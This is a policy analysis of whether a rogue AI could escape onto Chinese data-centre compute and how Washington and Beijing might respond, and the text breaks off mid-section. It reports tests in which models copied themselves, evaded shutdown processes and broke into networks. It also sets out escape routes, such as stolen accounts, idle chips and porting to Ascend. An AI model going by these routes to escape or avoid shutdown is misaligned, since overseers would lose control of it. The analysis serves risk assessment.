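Chinese companies also rent about a million H100e in other countries. American controls have long allowed this, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Scott objected to it at the December hearing and named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access that especially affect Malaysia and Singapore, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To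 Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would further restrict remote use by Chinese companies and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The rented machines are all outside the Chinese pool, so limits on renting them do not affect a program running inside it.

### The dispute over back doors in the H20

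On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, the CAC summoned the company and told it to explain the risk of back doors in the chip and submit evidence. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The CAC pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

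Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and nobody has published evidence of one in the H20. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that the chips shouldn't have them, because hackers would eventually find and use any built-in kill switch. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have held spare keys to. The government gave it up after researchers found flaws in it.

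Chinese state media attacked the chip anyway, officials urged companies not to buy it, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. The CAC had acted because American politicians were discussing a tracking requirement, even though the chip had no known off switch. A chip with a foreign-controlled off switch would presumably meet more resistance in China.

McGuire doubts that security was the real reason. China is so short of computing power that turning down H20s made little sense, and McGuire thinks Beijing was almost certainly bargaining for better chips. Washington did offer the H200 four months later, but this explanation fits less easily with Beijing's decision to let in only small numbers of H200s too. Chinese officials also wanted to build up demand for Huawei's chips, and they could cite the Chip Security Act as a respectable reason for doing so.

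Chinese companies were much less worried than their government. They ordered H200s as soon as they could, and by late 2026 were paying three times the previous year's price for them. An American off switch would therefore deter Chinese officials more than engineers, but officials decide which chips get through customs. Beijing could ban the chips that had the switch or pay engineers to disable it. Either way, the switch would make Ascend chips more attractive, because Washington can't turn them off.

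### How long a total supply cut would take

Suppose the United States and its allies stopped every chip and every piece of memory from reaching China, including smuggled ones. The chips already there would keep working until their owners retired them. If owners retire a fifth each year and add none, the stock after *t* years is

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = 0.8<sup>*t*</sup> × *S*<sub>0</sub>

where *S*<sub>0</sub> is the stock at the start. After two years 64% remains. The stock takes just over three years to halve and more than ten to fall to a tenth.

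China would also keep making chips. Without foreign memory or dies, it can make roughly half a million H100e a year now and about a million a year by 2028. The table uses an assumed output of 750,000 in the first year of the cut and a million in the second.

| Stock at the start (H100e) | After two years, no new chips | After two years, with Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1.9 million | 3.5 million |
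| 4 million | 2.6 million | 4.2 million |
| 5 million | 3.2 million | 4.8 million |

The stock shrinks only while annual production is less than a fifth of it. If production were a million H100e a year, the stock would eventually settle at 5 million, whatever its starting size. McGuire's most generous assumption for Huawei is 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, or about 2 million H100e. If Huawei made that many in each of the two years, a stock of 4 million H100e would grow to more than 6 million despite the cut, though McGuire considers that level of production unlikely.

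A retirement rate of a fifth of the chips each year is probably too high. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory, a rate of about 9% a year under heavy use. Some of those chips may have worked again after a repair. Owners usually replace chips because better ones are available, so a country that couldn't buy better ones would keep its old ones longer.

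Washington could also try to slow the chip factories. The third bill attached to the defence package, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules with it. Of the American tools, this one comes closest to affecting Ascend chips, because SMIC's machines need spare parts and repairs. Negotiators have softened the bill, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

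Even if every Chinese factory closed on the first day, a stock of 4 million H100e would still have about 430,000 left after ten years, enough to run tens of thousands of copies of a large model. A supply cut can limit what China builds later in the decade, but it would not work as an emergency measure against an AI that is already running.

### What Western law requires at home

No American or EU law specifically requires a cloud company to look for a rogue AI among its customers' programs, or to cut one off when it finds one. Western law therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a rogue AI is shut out of Western data centres and that only China is a problem.

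The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists loss of control among those risks and gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawal would stop the developer from selling the model but wouldn't affect a copy running on a stolen account.

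A separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires cloud and data centre companies to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, while China gives an ordinary company four hours.

American law requires less. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident if it kills or injures somebody. If a model escaped without hurting anyone, the developer might have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. These rules place no obligations on the company whose servers the model has reached. Ansari notes that Britain relies on voluntary testing before release.

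In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have gone further. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines promptly. It would not have covered a customer renting one server. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

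With court approval, American authorities can remove malicious software from computers in the United States. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI used nine warrants to delete PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese hackers, from about 4,200 computers without the owners having to do anything. But the operation took months, even though investigators already knew how to recognize PlugX and make it delete itself. A rogue AI that could rewrite its own software would be much harder to find and remove.

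The phrase "outside Western regimes" overstates the contrast, because the West has hardly any regime for rogue AI. On paper, China's rules on cloud customers' identities and incident reports are stricter than America's. The American advantage is mostly practical. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, their contracts let them suspend a suspicious customer, and their security teams would probably believe a warning from the FBI or a rival company. A Chinese company might respond just as fast to the Cyberspace Administration of China, but it wouldn't take orders from the FBI.

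### Is a smaller Chinese pool a safer one?

The best argument for export controls here is that they keep the pool small. McGuire expected Huawei to produce no more than about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if it had far more factory capacity than public estimates suggested. By contrast, 3 million H200s in one year would have given China more compute than its factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four big companies had shared them equally, each could have built a data centre with 750,000 of the chips.

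A rogue AI could train a successor on clusters of that size, but not on a few scattered servers. Scarcity may also make theft easier to notice, because an owner with customers queuing for every server has a good reason to ask why one is busy when nobody is paying for it. But the controls can't make the pool so small that a single copy of the AI has nowhere to run.

Critics reply that the controls are creating a Chinese supply that no foreigner can influence. *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026), a weak source, reports projections by the investment research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, and that the share held by Chinese chips will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027. Bernstein also expects Chinese capacity to exceed demand by 2028, which is hard to believe while memory is so short and prices are rising. Park acknowledges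 the memory problem. Even so, Chinese chips are surely taking a growing share of the market as Nvidia's share shrinks.

It is unclear how much of this the controls caused, since Beijing has itself kept out many of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. The critics are right that a country with its own supply is less vulnerable to a foreign embargo. But selling China more chips wouldn't let anyone abroad stop a rogue AI either, because the seller would gain some influence over the next purchase but no influence over what runs on the chips already sold.

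Renting chips abroad is different because their owner can still shut them off. If a Chinese developer trains a model in Johor and it escapes onto neighbouring machines, the cloud company and the Malaysian police can cut the power. American senators have good reasons to dislike these rentals, which help Chinese companies catch up with American ones and might help the Chinese military. But if Congress ends them, Chinese developers will do more of their training at home, where only Chinese companies and officials can switch off the machines.

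## Could a rogue AI get and use Chinese compute?

An AI that escaped from a developer inside China could probably use Chinese chips straight away, because it would already be running on some. An AI that escaped abroad would have more trouble, mainly getting access to a machine. Once it had access, the difference between Nvidia and Huawei chips would slow it down but probably wouldn't stop it. About 24 H100s can run one copy of the largest open-weight model, so a thousandth of China's current stock could run 125 to 200 copies. Training a better successor would take roughly ten times that many chips, close together, for most of a year.

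No one has published a test of an AI against the defences of a Chinese commercial data centre. The evidence comes from laboratories and simulated networks, so applying it to China takes some guesswork.

### Where the AI starts

The difficulty depends on where the AI starts and whether people help it.

| Barrier | AI escapes abroad | AI escapes inside China | Thieves bring it to China |
|---|---|---|---|
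| Network border | Must send its weights in, unless a copy is there already | Only in the way if it wants Western chips | Thieves send or carry the weights |
| Identity and payment | Needs a Chinese identity or someone else's account | Starts with its developer's access | Thieves use their own |
| Spare capacity | Must find idle chips or displace a customer | Already has some | Thieves assign it chips |
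| Chip software | Ready for Nvidia, probably not for Ascend | Ready for whatever its developer uses | Thieves' engineers adapt it |

An AI that escaped from a company in California would find most of the world's chips in the American pool, which is seven times the size of China's. It would want Chinese chips mainly because American investigators can't follow it to China. It could also pay to use Chinese models without moving, because DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access worldwide. It would then be using a different AI, which might be more willing to follow harmful instructions. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. But this access wouldn't give the rogue AI a safe place to run, and the provider could close its account.

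An AI that escapes inside China would be outside its pursuers' reach in the Western pool. Moving from China to the Western pool may also be easier than the reverse, because Chinese companies already rent about a million H100e abroad and their staff log in to those machines every day. An AI with its developer's passwords could use the same connections.

A rogue model built by a Chinese lab would not necessarily start inside China. Chinese labs do most of their frontier training abroad, so a Chinese model could escape in Malaysia and have to get into Chinese systems from outside, as an American model would, though it would have its developer's logins to use there.

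An American AI could get onto Chinese compute if thieves stole its weights, took them to China, and provided the chips and engineers to run it. The AI would then have to escape only from the thieves. They might have removed its safeguards, wouldn't have the original developer's monitoring tools, and would be slow to report an escape because that would mean admitting the theft. Stealing the weights would be hard, since leading companies guard them closely. Distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs, is much easier, but it produces a different AI and doesn't bring the original to China.

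### Getting onto a machine

The network border is a fairly weak barrier until officials close it, because a lot of ordinary business traffic crosses it every day. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open model, is about 1.4 terabytes. Sending it would take a little over three hours on a one-gigabit line, and probably longer on a busy international one. But an AI built on Kimi K3 wouldn't have to send the weights, because copies are already on Chinese servers. It would only need to send its instructions, its notes and any changes to the model.

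China's identity checks should stop most attempts to open a new account, but not the use of a stolen one. Renting servers honestly would also be expensive. In early 2025, an eight-H100 server rented for 75,000 yuan a month. One copy of Kimi K3 needs three servers, which would cost 225,000 yuan (about $33,000) a month at that price, and 80 copies would cost about $2.7 million a month. Rents have probably risen since.

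A rogue AI is easier to notice when chips are scarce, but even a busy data centre has some unbooked chips. Shenzhen's cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs was 92% booked, and the other 800 chips have enough memory for about 50 copies of Kimi K3. A rogue AI might also be able to use old chips that nobody wants to rent.

### From CUDA to CANN

Nvidia's chips run software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. A program compiled for one won't run on the other, so engineers have to adapt a model before they can move it.

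Much of the model needs no adapting. The weights are just numbers. Developers usually describe the model's structure in PyTorch, a programming framework that works with many kinds of chip, and Huawei provides a plug-in that passes PyTorch's instructions to CANN. Four jobs remain:

1. *Converting the numbers.* Some chips can't calculate in the format the developer used. DeepSeek trains its models in 8-bit floating point, which the Ascend 910C doesn't support, so it converts them to 8-bit integers for that chip, according to Tech Buzz China.
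2. *Replacing the kernels.* A kernel is a short program that performs one operation very fast on one kind of chip. CANN includes kernels for common operations. Engineers must rewrite any that the developer wrote specially for Nvidia, because Ascend chips divide up the arithmetic and move data differently.
3. *Reconnecting the chips.* A large model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia and Huawei have separate software for this.
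4. *Checking and tuning.* Engineers compare the new version's outputs with the original's, then look for whatever is making it slow.

DeepSeek V4 shows that a leading model can run on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Tech Buzz China estimates that the roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators reportedly allocated to DeepSeek could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day with the larger version of V4, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller one. DeepSeek's customers use an estimated 3 to 10 trillion a day, so Ascend chips could plausibly run the whole service.

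V4 is weaker evidence that Ascends can be used for training. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used them for some of V4's training, but Huawei hasn't said which stage, and the expensive initial training may have happened on Nvidia chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train an earlier model on Ascends even with help from Huawei's engineers. Tech Buzz China estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches about three Ascend 950DTs for running models, but eight to ten for training them. A rogue AI would therefore find it easier to keep itself running on Ascends than to train models on them.

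V4 also had help from engineers at DeepSeek and Huawei. An American model that escaped alone would have no ready-made Ascend version of itself, and it would need an Ascend chip to test one on.

Even so, the software barrier is falling. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code, and developers now release models that already work on Ascend. According to Remler, Zhipu's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 was compatible with Huawei chips when it came out in February 2026. Each such release gives the next programmer, who may well be an AI, a worked example. AI is suited to rewriting kernels because it can run its new version, compare the result with the old one and try again. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a finding by the AI evaluator METR that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

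A rogue AI might not need to adapt its software to use Chinese compute. By ChinaTalk's count, Nvidia chips made up about half of China's compute at the end of 2025, and CUDA software runs on them as it does elsewhere. An AI could start on those chips and work on an Ascend version later. If it were only trying to survive, it could also accept one that runs at a fifth of its proper speed, which would be too slow for a company to sell.

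### What the tests show

AI systems have been able to copy themselves under easy conditions for two years. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a system built on an open model from Meta made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and one built on an open model from Alibaba did so in nine of ten. They later tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. The researchers had told the systems to replicate and given them free access to the machine, so these results don't show whether an AI could get into a guarded Chinese server.

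The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested whether models would copy themselves without being told to. Over half of the 21 models in its 2025 study showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to Concordia AI. The laboratory's latest risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), describes a harder test in which 21 model versions had to keep a service available while an automatic process kept shutting it down. Eighteen started at least one extra copy in some trials. Only seven ever set up a copy that the process couldn't reach, and the most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 70% of the time.

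These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so today's would probably do better. But the test gave them permission to start new copies inside one cluster, so it shows what a model might do with access it already has. That is most relevant to an AI escaping from a Chinese developer. Some highly capable models in the study never replicated too much, so a model that is able to do this isn't always inclined to.

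The more recent *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that models can combine hacking with self-replication without human help, and it includes a chain of copies across machines in different places. The paper also warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such an AI on purpose. It doesn't establish how long such copies would last against a Chinese cloud company's security team.

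RepliBench, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the separate skills an AI would need to replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were better at obtaining money and compute than at copying themselves onto the machines and staying there. In the first round of tests, earlier that year, models had struggled with identity checks. AISI simulated cloud and payment companies where it could, and warns that passing every test wouldn't guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish. A simulated Western provider is also a poor substitute for a Chinese one that asks for a business licence.

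AI ability has changed most in breaking into networks. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues judged the danger of advanced attacks by AI acting alone to be low, because the leading models had limited success in their tests. In April, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

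AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. The network imitated an ordinary company, so the test didn't cover the software that assigns jobs in a Chinese data centre, or copying a model there afterwards. Still, $168 is far less than $33,000 a month in rent. If real Chinese networks are no better protected than Zero Energy, identity checks and high prices will be less effective against a model like this one than against honest customers.

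The weights of both Astra models are private. Chinese models trail the American frontier by months, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026), so an open model with hacking skills similar to Astra's could appear in 2027. Anyone in China with enough chips could then run it, even if no one stole Astra's weights and neither model escaped from OpenAI.

There is less evidence on whether a rogue model would try to use Chinese compute. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, notes that agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, and argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. But an agent that leaves a test to improve its score may not try to keep running afterwards. Concordia AI's Risk Monitor scores models for both dangerous abilities and safety. Its risk indices rose severalfold soon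 after a new version of the monitor launched on 19 July, as AI Safety in China reports, so a change in measurement may explain part of the rise. The scores also can't show whether a Chinese data centre would keep a rogue model out.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that tests could also miss dangerous abilities, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

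### How large a foothold would be

Kimi K3 is a useful example because its size is public and it is close to the frontier. AKE Group reports that independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several benchmarks in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Eighteen H100s could hold them, and three standard servers, with 24 H100s in total, would leave about 500 gigabytes of working memory.

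If an AI controls a share *f* of a stock of *S* H100e, and each copy needs *n* chips, it can run

*N* = *f* × *S* / *n*

copies. China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, leaving out the smaller Chinese chipmakers. A thousandth of that is 1,900, enough for about 80 copies. Each copy can work on many tasks at once, because the chips can read a weight from memory once and use it for several sessions. With 50 sessions per copy, each gets about 10 gigabytes of working memory, and the AI has some 4,000 sessions in parallel. Fifty is an assumption, and long tasks might need more memory than that.

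The stock has grown since, so the table uses 4 million H100e, the middle of the range for late 2026. It also adds GLM-5 and a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters. All models are at 4 bits.

| Model | H100s per copy | Copies on 1/10,000 of the stock | Copies on 1/1,000 | Copies on 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, 744 billion parameters | 8 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 24 | 16 | 170 | 1,700 |
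| Imaginary model, 10 trillion | 88 | 4 | 45 | 450 |

The number of copies a rogue AI could run depends more on its share of China's compute stock than on the model's size. Going from a ten-thousandth of the stock to a hundredth would allow a hundred times as many copies, while the largest model considered here needs only 11 times as many chips as the smallest. But a hundredth of the stock is 40,000 H100e, half of what Huawei has at Horinger, and taking that much unnoticed would be very hard. A ten-thousandth is 50 servers, which could be spread over 50 buildings.

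### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Running a model such as Kimi K3 depends much more on memory than on arithmetic. Part of the model consists of 896 smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through 16 of them. Processing a token uses 104 billion parameters, with about two operations for each. Producing one token for each of 50 sessions therefore takes about 10 trillion operations, which 24 H100s could do in 0.2 milliseconds at their rated speed.

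Reading the weights takes far longer. If the 50 tokens go to experts at random, the share of experts in use is

1 − (1 − 16/896)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 59%

so the chips have to read about 0.8 terabytes. Together, 24 H100s can read 80 terabytes a second, so this takes 10 milliseconds, about 50 times as long as the arithmetic. Real systems are slower, because the chips also have to exchange results.

Nvidia's H20 would suit an escaped AI well because it has 96 gigabytes of memory, slightly faster than the H100's. Twenty H20s could run Kimi K3 about as well as 24 H100s, though they count as only 3 H100e. China's 1.5 million H20s could hold about 75,000 copies of the model. Sixteen Ascend 950PRs could also hold it, but reading the weights would take about three times as long as on twenty H20s.

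Export controls that limited chips' arithmetic speed have therefore hindered AI training in China more than they have reduced the number of places where a trained model could run.

### What training a successor would take

Tech Buzz China estimates that the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so the estimate assumes the same amount as Meituan's LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs (about 25,000 H100e) would need around 49 days for the run, or up to 146 in a pessimistic case.

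A thousandth of China's stock equals about 8,000 of those chips. If they were all in one cluster, the run would take about 300 days. The main run may be a fifth or less of the whole programme, which includes experiments and failed attempts. If so, the programme would take more than four years. Tech Buzz China thinks 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips could support such a programme in much of a year.

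An AI whose chips were scattered among hundreds of server rooms couldn't train a model on them at all, since one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Tech Buzz China says that different makes of chip can't simply be combined into one training cluster. They can run separate copies of a finished model without trouble, so a rogue AI could use a mixture of stolen machines to keep itself running but would struggle to train on them.

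An AI might still improve itself without training a new model from scratch. DeepSeek's updated V4-Flash, released at the end of July 2026, has the same size and architecture as the April version. DeepSeek says extra training after the main run was enough for it to beat the preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests. Much of this later training consists of generating and scoring large numbers of answers, which copies of the model can do independently. Updating the weights still requires a proper cluster, but the total compute needed is far smaller than for training from scratch.

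Research into better methods falls somewhere in between. A thousandth of the Chinese stock is about half of DeepSeek's reported Huawei allocation, counting each Huawei chip as half an H100. That would be enough compute for a respectable research program if the AI could use the chips together and openly. A hidden AI couldn't, so it would probably be limited to small experiments and later training.

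### Is a small refuge enough?

One view is that a rogue AI needs only a few servers, because it survives unless its pursuers find every copy. The number of servers it starts with might hardly matter if it could grow, since one copy that doubled every week would become 128 copies in seven weeks. To grow, the AI would have to gain machines faster than it lost them. At $168 per break-in it might, at least until defenders began to respond.

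The opposing view is that such an AI would soon be hopelessly behind. The world has a little over 50 million H100e, about 12,000 times a thousandth of China's stock. AI companies and governments could run far more copies of newer models to search for intruders and fix weaknesses. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, new models will handle tasks eight times as long after a year, while the rogue AI will have improved only a little. It could download and use newer open models, but it would then depend on AIs that might not share its goals.

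The second view is more convincing if the AI is trying to win a contest with the rest of the world from a few hidden servers. It is much less convincing if the AI only needs to survive or to carry out a single damaging attack, since an attack doesn't require it to keep up for long. Most of the pursuers' advantage also depends on their being allowed into the data centre where the AI is hiding.

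## Would Beijing act on a warning, and what agreement could cover both pools?

Chinese officials would probably act quickly on an American warning about a few servers if their own engineers could check it, but would probably stall if Washington asked them to close a whole campus without offering proof. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. They haven't agreed on any way to inspect each other's data centres.

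### How seriously Beijing takes loss of control

China's leaders now mention the danger often. AI Safety in China reports that at the Davos forum in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, compared AI to highway driving, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in the event's nine years. Graylin and colleagues report that one of his four themes was keeping AI safe and controllable, and that he distinguished risks inside AI systems from risks outside them. A leading safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

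In September, the CAC flagged loss of control and TC260 covered it at length in Framework 3.0. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi raised the issue with Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control.

Regulators' daily practice is less reassuring. People close to them told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Regulators pay less attention to catastrophic misuse, such as AI-designed weapons, and to AI escaping control. Graylin therefore expects proposals about loss of control to get little traction in Beijing, and sees better prospects for joint work against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote another part of the same report,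 is more hopeful. He calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking and thinks the Chinese idea of safety is starting to widen. The two may be describing different people, since Triolo writes mostly about the institutes that test models, rather than the regulators who would get the call in an emergency.

Chinese experts don't agree either. One state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority, but a report co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the CAC's internet conference warned that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival", according to Concordia AI.

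In May 2026, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that he had asked people involved in Framework 2.0 what its new language meant. They told him that safety was on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought about it. By the time he spoke, Anthropic had shown officials its Mythos model's hacking abilities. Sheehan had heard that some Chinese officials were shaken and that others saw it as one more cybersecurity problem.

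Gewirtz adds that the Party under Xi plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he can think of. An official who always prepares for the worst might believe a warning that an AI had escaped just as readily as he might believe that the Americans had made it up.

Beijing would be more likely to act on a warning that described a break-in than on one that described a rogue AI. An official who is unsure about rogue AI still knows how to deal with a foreign program on a Chinese server, and has the legal power to do it. The official would also have to take much less on trust if the warning listed the addresses running stolen accounts and included their traffic than if it claimed that a superintelligence was loose in Inner Mongolia.

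### What the two governments have agreed

The first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct contact on AI safety then largely stopped. Gewirtz says the new Trump administration mocked the subject until Mythos led it to accept that the dangers were real.

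Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, named the planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the three most important results of the visit, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). By contrast, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* listed AI among the important issues the summit barely touched.

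Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The American version calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for it.

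China's commerce ministry says the follow-up will also go through the trade talks. A dispute over tariffs could therefore stop the people who are supposed to discuss escaped AI from meeting. This arrangement also puts economic officials in charge of a channel that would need engineers and police available at any hour.

The most detailed public agenda for the next round is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Based on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, the post lists questions for November: which model behaviours count as serious loss of control; which incidents each side must report, how fast and with what information; and what happens to a side that fails to report. It specifically mentions models escaping, so at least some people on the Chinese side are considering that kind of emergency.

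Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November didn't publicly settle those questions. Trump told the other leaders that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent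 said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. But the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to chips that week. On 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Trump and Xi are supposed to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The choice Beijing would face

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that a rogue AI has taken over part of Huawei's Horinger campus, and asks it to shut the whole site for three days. At early 2025 rents, the site's 81,000 H100e would earn about 25 million yuan a day. The shutdown would therefore lose roughly 76 million yuan ($11 million) in rent, and the damage to customers could be much greater.

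The table counts that lost rent as 1 and gives the other outcomes invented values, to show how the decision works.

| | The warning is true | The warning is mistaken or a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing shuts the site | −1: three days of lost work | −10: lost work, and Washington learns it can close Chinese sites by asking |
| Beijing refuses | −100: the AI spreads and does damage | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance, in Beijing's view, that the warning is true. Shutting down costs *C* = 1 either way, plus *T* = 9 if it was a trick. Refusing costs the damage *L* = 100 if the warning was true, minus any advantage *A* that the AI gives its host. Shutting down is the better choice when

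*p* > (*C* + *T*) / (*L* − *A* + *T*)

With no advantage from the AI, this comes to 10/109, so Beijing would only have to think the warning had about a 9% chance of being true.

The threshold rises quickly if Washington asks for more. A request to shut down China's whole stock, which is about 49 times the size of Horinger, would raise it to 53%. The threshold would also rise, to about 34%, if Chinese officials thought the AI would mainly attack Americans and the damage to China would be only 20. An AI that offered its hosts something worth 50, such as help with weapons research or chip design, would raise the threshold in the original case from 9% to 17%.

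Most of the original 9% threshold comes from the fear of a trick, and without that fear it would fall to 1%. Washington could reduce the fear by closing comparable American sites at the same moment, since few people would accept such a loss for a hoax. It could also ask Beijing only to disconnect a building from the internet, which stops the AI spreading and lets Chinese engineers inspect the machines before anyone decides to cut the power. Beijing should nearly always accept a request to isolate 20 servers, because even a false alarm would disrupt very little.

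But Washington might not send the warning at all. If an American company's best model had escaped to a server in Hohhot, the Chinese government would learn from a precise warning where to find the weights. Officials there could disconnect the server, copy its disks and study the model. American officials might prefer to keep quiet for a day and try to hack the server themselves. The AI could copy itself elsewhere during that day, and if Chinese defenders caught the Americans breaking in, they would be even less likely to believe a later warning. An agreement would need to settle in advance what happens to captured weights. For example, it could require technicians from both countries to watch the disks being destroyed.

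Published scenarios illustrate these problems but aren't evidence of how governments would behave. In *AI 2027*, written in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies steal an American model and the two countries race each other. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal that both governments trust, and the AIs then use it to serve their own goals. The leaders' mistake is to count the advantage *A* and overlook the damage *L*.

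In *Robot Insurgency*, an exercise run by the research institute RAND, players acting as senior American officials respond to cyberattacks before they know that AI agents are responsible. They must first work out whom to blame, as would Chinese officials who received a warning. A 2025 RAND study by Michael Vermeer considers releasing specialised AI programs to hunt a rogue AI or displace it from the machines it occupies. In China's case, those programs would have to run inside Chinese data centres, where any official would reasonably take them for an American cyberweapon.

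### What an agreement could check

Five kinds of proposal could apply to both pools. The last column gives a rough idea of how much compute each one could miss.

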